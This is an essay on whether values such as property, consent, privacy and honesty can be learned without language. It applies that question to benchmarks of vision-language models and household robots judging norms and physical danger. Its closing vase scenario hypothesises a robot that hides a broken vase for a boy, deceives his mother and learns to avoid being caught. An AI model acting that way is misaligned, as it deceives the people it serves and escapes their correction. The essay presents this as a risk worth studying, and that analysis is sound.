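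Searle claims that all such facts require language. A tribe could have a language without money, private property or government, he says, but not the reverse. His reason is that people create these facts by representing them as already existing, as when a chairman ends a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned." Some of these facts have hardly any basis beyond that representation. Most of the money in a bank account exists only as a record of the amount, and a company is not the same as its buildings or its staff.

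Other cases fit his claim less well. *On Searle’s notion of institutional facts* (2019) discusses a tribe he imagined that still treats a line of stones as a boundary after the line has collapsed. A wordless observer could notice that people stop there although nothing blocks their way, and infer that the stones matter for some reason other than their physical effects. But she couldn't tell whether they mark a farm, a grave or a place people think is haunted.

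Searle accepts that a group can make Sally its boss just by treating her as the boss. He counts this as representing her as the boss, even without an explicit declaration. But the more kinds of behaviour he counts as representation, the weaker his claim about language becomes. Colin McGinn, whom Tieffenbach quotes, asks why anyone has to say that something is money if everyone already regards and uses it as money. McGinn agrees that there can be no marriage without the concept of marriage, but sees no need to utter the word. His view leaves open whether anyone could acquire the concept without language.

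### Bones, toys and queues

Some animal behavior looks like respect for property but may not be. A dog guards its bone, and in many species an intruder usually gives way to the animal that already holds a territory. The intruder may give way simply because a fight would do it more harm than the territory would do it good. Scrub-jays that move their food after another bird has watched them hide it don't seem to expect others to respect their claim.

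An owner still owns her bicycle when she lends it to someone else, so a learner could look for claims that still hold when the owner is absent or too weak to defend them. Toddlers protest when someone takes their toys, but a dog might do the same. Three-year-olds may also protest on behalf of another person, which is closer to recognising a right, but by then they have heard "that's hers" many times and may have learned the idea through language.

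Queues are a better case against Searle. A tourist who doesn't speak the local language can see where to stand and will notice the glares if she pushes in. If someone steps aside to pick up a glove, people let him back in, so his place in the queue is a status separate from where he is standing. It exists because everyone accepts it, and nobody has to mention it. Levy notes that some philosophers see a moral reason behind this convention, since people expect everyone to follow it and plan accordingly. An observer could learn about that reason too, from the annoyance of a man who misses his bus because somebody pushed in.

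The tourist has her own language, though, and may have learned about queues at home. Her success shows that people can learn and follow a convention without speaking, but not that creatures without language could have invented it.

Hume's discussion of property suggests a limit to what gestures can do. A farmer can give away a sheaf of corn by handing it over, but he can't do that with a house twenty leagues away or ten bushels of corn that he hasn't yet set aside. To transfer those or commit himself to next year's harvest, he needs some way to represent things he can't point to. So Searle's claim is much more convincing for mortgages than for queues.

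### Scenes that look the same

Each scene in the table could appear in a silent film, and the film would look the same whichever explanation was true.

| Value | Scene | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | A man spends Saturday at home | He promised to help a friend move house, or he promised nothing |
| Property | A girl rides away on a bicycle | It is hers, or she is stealing it |
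| Consent | A doctor injects a sleeping patient | He agreed to it beforehand, or he refused |
| Privacy | A nurse reads a patient's file | She is treating him, or he is her neighbour and she is curious |
| Rights | An official turns a man away from a polling station | He is entitled to vote there, or he isn't |
| Legal justice | A guard releases a prisoner after two years | The court sentenced him to two years, or to ten |

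Earlier footage would help with some of these, for example by showing the patient nod or shake his head. The prison sentence depends more completely on language, because the judge imposes it by saying the words in court rather than describing a sentence that already existed.

Words of agreement aren't always enough for consent. Hume compares a wounded man who promises money to a surgeon with a man who promises it to a robber. Both fear for their lives, but only the wounded man has to pay. A learner could see that the robber is threatening his victim and the surgeon is not, and could feel some of the victim's fear, so perception can help show which agreements are binding.

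Privacy also has a basis in feeling. People close doors, draw curtains and lower their voices, and most know how uncomfortable it is when someone stares at them. A learner could work out from this that people sometimes don't want others to see or hear them. But she couldn't work out why the nurse may read one patient's file and not another's, because that depends on the nurse's job and on rules about medical records.

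Rights are hard to learn from behaviour because people still have them when others violate them. Someone who watched only a country that tortured its prisoners would see no sign that the prisoners had a right not to be tortured. Searle treats human rights as a status that people give to everyone simply for being human, and thinks the idea took its present form in the European Enlightenment. Many people would object that prisoners had this right before anyone recognised it, and that a society couldn't make torture acceptable by agreeing that it was. Either way, a learner who has been in pain already knows part of why a right against torture is worth having.

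### Loyalty, freedom and authority

Loyalty is closer to feeling than to agreement, because people become attached to each other without deciding to. A small child clings to her parents, and an observer can see which of a man's friends stay with him when it would be easier to leave. But attachment doesn't determine everything people owe. A soldier may love his village and feel nothing for the government he has sworn to serve, and only the oath explains why others call him disloyal when he goes home.

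Freedom falls near the middle, between values that rest on feeling and values that exist by agreement. A baby struggles when someone holds her arms, and anyone can see that a locked door keeps a prisoner in. Yet a slave with an easygoing master may go where he likes all day, and a film of him could look just like a film of a free man. He is still a slave, because his master has the legal right to call him back at any moment.

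Authority is closer to agreement, although it can resemble the dominance visible among animals. A robber with a gun can make people obey him but has no right to their obedience. A judge has that right only because people accept a system of courts. Children begin to understand this early. According to Levy, three-year-olds think it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but wrong to hit someone whatever the teacher says.

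## Values in multimodal and embodied agents

A household robot must account for whose permission counts, what it may touch and whom it might hurt. Developers mostly specify these things in words. Anthropic publishes a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec, both long documents on how their models should behave, and robotics teams have started writing rules for robots too. The robot then has to recognise from its camera images where those rules apply.

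### Written rules for robots

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Developers can now put English rules into a model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write such rules. Given ordinary pictures from robots' cameras, a model suggested a risky addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator inserted it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Whether an instruction was bad depended heavily on context. For example, a robot may use the chainsaw on a table leg when demolishing a wooden structure, but not when clearing the dining table as a butler.

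A model agreed with people 84.3% of the time about which instructions were undesirable when it used the best generated rules, and less often when it used rules written by people or no rules. But Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often judge these instructions without considering the picture. For example, "Grab the chainsaw and swing it around" sounds bad whatever the picture shows.

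Their benchmark, ASIMOV, has a successor with videos, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). Its scenarios are based on hospital injury reports, such as one about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. Given written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini. The written and filmed scenarios were separate sets, so some of the gap may come from harder cases. But video also adds a difficulty, because the model has to notice a small white object and recognise it as a pill, which a written scenario would simply mention.

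Jindal and colleagues also gave models written rules about a robot's limits and asked them to point at objects in a picture. One rule said that the robot could lift up to 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, so the models had to judge an object's weight from its appearance. Models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, although the rules were short and contained no difficult moral ideas.

Google DeepMind's robots have improved since then. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from reasoning about what an instruction means down to avoiding collisions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when unsure. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the newest reasoning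 model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. It also follows written safety limits better than its predecessor and other leading models. Even so, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model in healthcare, transport or other work where a malfunction could kill someone.

### Norms in first-person video

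Most of these tests are about injury. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of norms with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed by people wearing cameras. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The person with the camera should help but could get stuck too, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first. Models had to choose both the right action and the right justification. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did both 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

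The researchers also tried replacing the video with a detailed written description, or with nothing. GPT-4o answered 17.7% of the questions correctly with nothing, 21.0% with the description and 39.8% with the video. The score with nothing is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer from the question alone. The low score with the description is more surprising, but another model wrote the descriptions and may have left out details that decided the answer, such as a glance or the distance between two people.

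In these tests, the model can tell from the question that a norm is at stake. *NormAct* (2026) removes that hint. Each task has an ordinary goal that an agent can reach with or without breaking a norm. Nobody mentions the norm, but the evidence for it is in view. A hypothetical example is a robot that has to fetch a chair and should notice that one of the chairs has somebody's coat on it. The researchers score reaching the goal and respecting the norm separately, so success at the first doesn't hide failure at the second.

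EgoNormia covers safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication, while NormAct covers public rules, etiquette, resources, privacy and ownership, and social relationships. Neither benchmark has a category for honesty or fairness, which are harder to film than the norms they do cover. A buyer could therefore learn little from a good score on either about whether the robot would help somebody cheat.

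### The same dilemma in words and pictures

Suppose a model has learned from text that ten deaths are worse than one. To find out whether it still acts on this when it sees the people, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built the Moral Dilemma Simulation. Their software generates dilemmas and draws them in the style of a sandbox video game. Each model faced the same dilemmas in three ways:

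- Text: a short written description.
- Caption: the model first described the picture and copied out the text printed in it, then decided from what it had written.
- Image: the model decided directly from the picture, which included the text of the dilemma.

A difference between text and caption would come from the extra detail, and a difference between caption and image from vision itself.

In one experiment, models chose whether to take an action that would save some people and kill others, in ratios from one saved for every ten killed to ten saved for every one killed. With text, Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. Captions gave results similar to text for most models. With images, Llama acted 30–35% of the time at every ratio. Switching from text to images took LLaVA 34B, an older model with little safety training, from hardly ever acting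 to almost always acting, regardless of the ratio.

Someone who thinks it is always wrong to sacrifice people would also ignore the numbers, but she would do so even when the case was described in writing. The models' answers changed with the format, which is hard to defend on any moral theory.

Pictures also weakened other moral constraints. The table shows how two features of a dilemma affected the log odds that a model would act. A negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

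| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, when acting used someone's death as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| LLaVA 34B, when acting benefited the decision-maker | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Here extra detail accounts for some of the change, and seeing the picture for the rest.

Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers do most of their safety training on text, and striking visual details may lead a model to describe what it sees instead of reasoning about what to do. But they found exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than the others in weighing numbers, and Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL model.

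In the caption condition, the model wrote out the facts before deciding, which may have helped it whether or not a picture was present. A better comparison between caption and image would have the model write out the facts and then decide with the picture still in view. If the numbers then affected its decision again, developers could fix much of the problem by making robots describe the situation in words before they act.

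These results seem to conflict with those from the hiking videos, where seeing the scene helped. The videos may have helped because they contained facts that the written descriptions had missed. In the dilemmas, the text already contained everything that mattered, so the picture could add little except distraction.

### Several acts in one picture

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each picture with several written actions, 21,977 in all. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and said whether they had relied on the text, the picture or both. One picture shows someone visibly overheated, in public and in daylight, with a concerned older adult. Raters judged accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger to be neutral because of what they could see, although the action sounds risky. They judged pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle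 to be wrong regardless of the picture.

The main test measured how often models ranked two actions for the same picture in the same order as people did, counting only pairs whose average human ratings differed by at least a point. Guessing would score 0.50, and the six models scored between 0.53 and 0.62. A person whose ratings the researchers had held out scored 0.72 when compared with two others. The same models looked excellent on a standard measure of overall ranking, where they all scored at least 0.93.

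Some of the weakness may come from coarse ratings. A model that gave both actions the same rating got half a point, the average score for guessing, and asking models to reason step by step led to more ties. But people did better using the same five-point scale. Models had the most trouble when people had judged one action from the picture alone and the other from the picture and text together.

Park and colleagues then examined the models' explanations. Where people had relied at least partly on the picture, 54–79% of the explanations were based on the written action alone or on nothing specific, though many of them described the picture. When an explanation did seem to depend on the picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch, and the rating changed by a point or more in only 31–44% of cases. When an explanation seemed to depend on the text, they removed the text, and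 the rating changed in 49–66% of cases.

Removing the image changes the verdict about a third of the time, so Park and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it "rarely" does. Still, a robot that says it relied on what it saw might often have reached the same verdict without looking, so its explanations are a poor way to check whether it has connected a value to the scene.

### Differences between values

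Two benchmarks report results by value. *Moralise* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,481 real photographs with text to ask 19 models whether something was morally wrong and, if so, which of 13 values it violated. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,160 generated scenes in which part of the meaning is in a character's speech bubble. Its scores combine judging whether an act is wrong, naming the moral foundation it violates, and choosing what to say. Later additions include results for GPT-5.

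| Value | Judged right or wrong correctly, three OpenAI models (Lin and colleagues) | Named the value correctly, same models | Combined score, GPT-5 (Yan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 96% | 88% | – |
| Fairness | 90% | 73% | 91% |
| Care | 88% | 45% | 83% |
| Authority | 92% | 61% | 72% |
| Loyalty | 87% | 71% | 70% |
| Liberty | 82% | 59% | 78% |
| Purity | 80% | 57% | 64% |

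Models do best on integrity, which Lin and colleagues define as being truthful and avoiding deception. Integrity depends on beliefs and intentions that a photograph can't show, but every photograph came with text, which can supply them. The result shows that models recognise dishonesty well when somebody has described enough of it. They also do well on fairness, which was hard to predict from photographs alone.

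Care looks weak in the second column partly because Lin and colleagues list "harm" as a separate value, and a model that answers "harm" for a neglected patient has largely understood the picture. GPT-5's low score for purity is harder to dismiss. People in an earlier study rated purity violations about as wrong as violations of care and fairness, but Yan and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and bias.

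Models were more accurate when the violation was in the text than in the photograph. According to the plain-language summary of *MORALISE*, they had the most trouble naming the value when the evidence was visual.

All these results are somewhat out of date. Lin and colleagues tested nothing newer than o4-mini, from early 2025, and the models in the Moral Dilemma Simulation also date from 2025 or earlier. Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. The leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are more capable and may do much better, but it isn't safe to assume they will. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat small open models at ordering actions, and the highest score came from one of those small models, Qwen3-VL 8B.

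### Poor eyesight, scarce data or missing grounding

Yan and colleagues tested whether these models' errors came from poor perception rather than poor understanding of values by replacing the pictures with descriptions. The score of mPLUG-Owl2, a weak model, rose from 48% to 68%, so poor perception was lowering its score. GPT-5 scored 77% with pictures and 73% with descriptions, so perception can't explain most of its errors. Within a family of models, larger ones made fewer visual mistakes but about as many mistakes that persisted in text.

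The other studies also give perception a limited role. Yang and colleagues checked that their models could read over 95% of the text in the pictures, including the numbers they later ignored. Rezaei and colleagues attributed less than a quarter of errors on their videos to perception and more than 70% to reasoning about norms. However, they relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what drove the answers.

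Scarce training data is a better explanation. People write a great deal about right and wrong, but seldom pair that writing with first-person video. Small amounts of relevant data seem to help. When Rezaei and colleagues let a model look up similar examples before answering, its performance improved by 10%. Jindal and colleagues trained models that followed physical limits better than any leading model of the time.

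But this explanation is compatible with missing grounding. A robot that can define privacy but still walks in on someone undressing has not fully grounded the concept, and too few examples may be the reason. Engineers need to know whether more examples would fix this. For spilled water, pills and personal space, they probably would, because the relevant facts are visible in the picture. But more pictures of people talking will not show which of them is lying, and *The Grounding Gap* found that adding images to training did little for abstract words.

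### A broken vase

A boy breaks his mother's vase while she is out and asks her household robot to get rid of the pieces before she sees them.

If he had asked the robot only to tidy up, it would make the same movements. It would sweep up the pieces, wrap them in newspaper so nobody got cut, and put them in the bin. The next day, the mother notices the empty shelf, assumes the cleaner broke the vase, and decides to deduct the cost from his pay.

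What the robot does depends on how it learned its values. Engineers could give it written values and have it use perception to recognise when they apply, train it through demonstration and correction with hardly any words, or build in social reactions and let it learn values from them, as a child might.

### Values from text

Suppose the robot's written values are to help the household, not to deceive its owner, and not to help others deceive her. The boy has said he wants the pieces gone before his mother sees them, so the robot doesn't need unusually good vision to recognise the problem. It can sweep up the sharp pieces, refuse to conceal what happened, and offer to help the boy tell his mother.

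Suppose a boy wants a household robot to help him hide something he has broken. Without speaking, he points at the pieces, then at the bin, and puts a finger to his lips. The robot has to infer the deception from what it sees, and experiments with pictures suggest that it might attend to the tidying and miss the request for secrecy.

Dividing a robot's planning and movement between models adds another difficulty. Hansen and Xu describe a reasoning model that plans and then hands each movement to a separate action model. The action model may receive only the instruction "put the pieces in the bin", which is honest in itself even when the plan is deceptive. If the reasoning model doesn't detect the deception, no later component is likely to.

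Text is useful for grounding helpfulness because it can specify whose goals count. *AIRIS* (2026) mentions work that judges whether help is appropriate based on the skills of the person and the robot, and on the social benefits and drawbacks for the person being helped. Here the boy receives the help, but the drawbacks fall on his mother and the cleaner, whom a written rule can mention.

The robot would also handle fairness reasonably well. It saw who broke the vase, and it can learn from text that people shouldn't pay for damage they didn't do. If the mother asks whether the cleaner broke it, the honest answer is also the fair one. If she doesn't ask, the robot needs a rule about when to volunteer information. Telling her would protect the cleaner, but few families would want a robot that reported everything the children did. If the rule is written down, families can at least read it and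 object to it, though knowing the rule doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it.

### Values from demonstration and correction

A robot trained mainly by watching people, and by being corrected when they push its arm away or press a stop button, might be the best at cleaning up. It would have seen many people pick up glass and would know to keep the boy's bare feet away. It could also tell from his glances at the door that he wants the pieces gone quickly. Hiding them well would count as excellent help under the narrow definition.

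A robot that learned values only from people's reactions would have trouble learning honesty. Suppose a boy breaks a vase and the robot hides the pieces in the bin so that his mother won't find out. The boy's relief rewards the robot, and his mother, who has the most reason to correct it, can't do so unless she finds out. Even if she finds the pieces and is angry, the robot has to guess what it did wrong, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. It might conclude that vases don't belong in the bin, or that it should have used the neighbours' bin.

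More supervision would help. The mother could stage accidents, watch through a camera and correct the robot whenever it hid one. After enough corrections, it might learn to leave broken things where she will see them. This habit would be useful, but it wouldn't stop the robot from giving a false answer about where the vase went, or help it recognize a secret that she would be happy for her son to keep, such as a birthday present hidden in the same cupboard.

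By watching people, a household robot could learn part of why it is unfair to blame a cleaner for something another person broke. If it has mostly seen people scold whoever broke the thing, it would not expect them to scold someone else. But if the cleaner in its house gets blamed for everything, it might learn that pattern just as easily. It would also struggle to see a deduction from the cleaner's pay as a punishment, because the money exists only as a number in an account.

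### Values from built-in social reactions

In a series of posts that began with *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain has two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns its concepts from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions such as pain, hunger and fear, and supplies the rewards that guide learning.

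Genes can't contain an instruction to enjoy honesty, because each child forms her concept of honesty during her life and the brain's built-in circuits have no way to find it. Byrnes tentatively proposes that these circuits instead react to simple cues, such as a face or a voice. The learning system gradually learns to predict the reactions from richer information, until thinking about a friend's disappointment can cause some discomfort. He suggests that people end up with something like two social rewards. One makes it pleasant when someone they care about is happy and unpleasant when that person suffers. The other makes it pleasant to think that people they admire approve of them. He offers this as a hypothesis about people and doesn't claim to know which reactions would make a machine safe.

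A robot with such reactions would want the boy to stop being frightened, which would give it a motive to help that neither a list of rules nor a record of corrections obviously provides. But sympathy alone also favours comforting lies. The robot might hide the vase at once, because the boy's distress is right in front of it and his mother's is hours away.

Wanting approval could correct this, but only if the robot can imagine what the mother would think if she knew. This requires understanding that she doesn't know yet, the kind of reasoning about beliefs that deaf people who learned to sign late found difficult. A robot capable of it would feel uneasy about the hidden vase even if she never looked in the bin, while one that could think only about her actual reactions would learn to avoid being caught. And if the people a robot admired valued covering for family above telling the truth, it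 would probably learn that value instead.

The cleaner's treatment might trouble this robot more than either of the others, because it could feel something when it sees him lose money he needs. But sympathy tends to be strongest for those who are close, and the robot spends far more time with the boy. A rule that nobody should pay for another person's mistake applies equally to the boy and to a cleaner the robot has met twice.

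Engineers can combine these designs, and to some extent they already do. Parada reports that a version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot body from fewer than 200 examples, while its safety limits are still written instructions. Byrnes's proposal also allows for a lot of teaching through language, since children with all the built-in reactions he describes still hear a great deal about lying. The mother may care much more about being deceived than about the vase. The robot could see that she is upset when she finds the pieces, but it would probably need to hear her say why.
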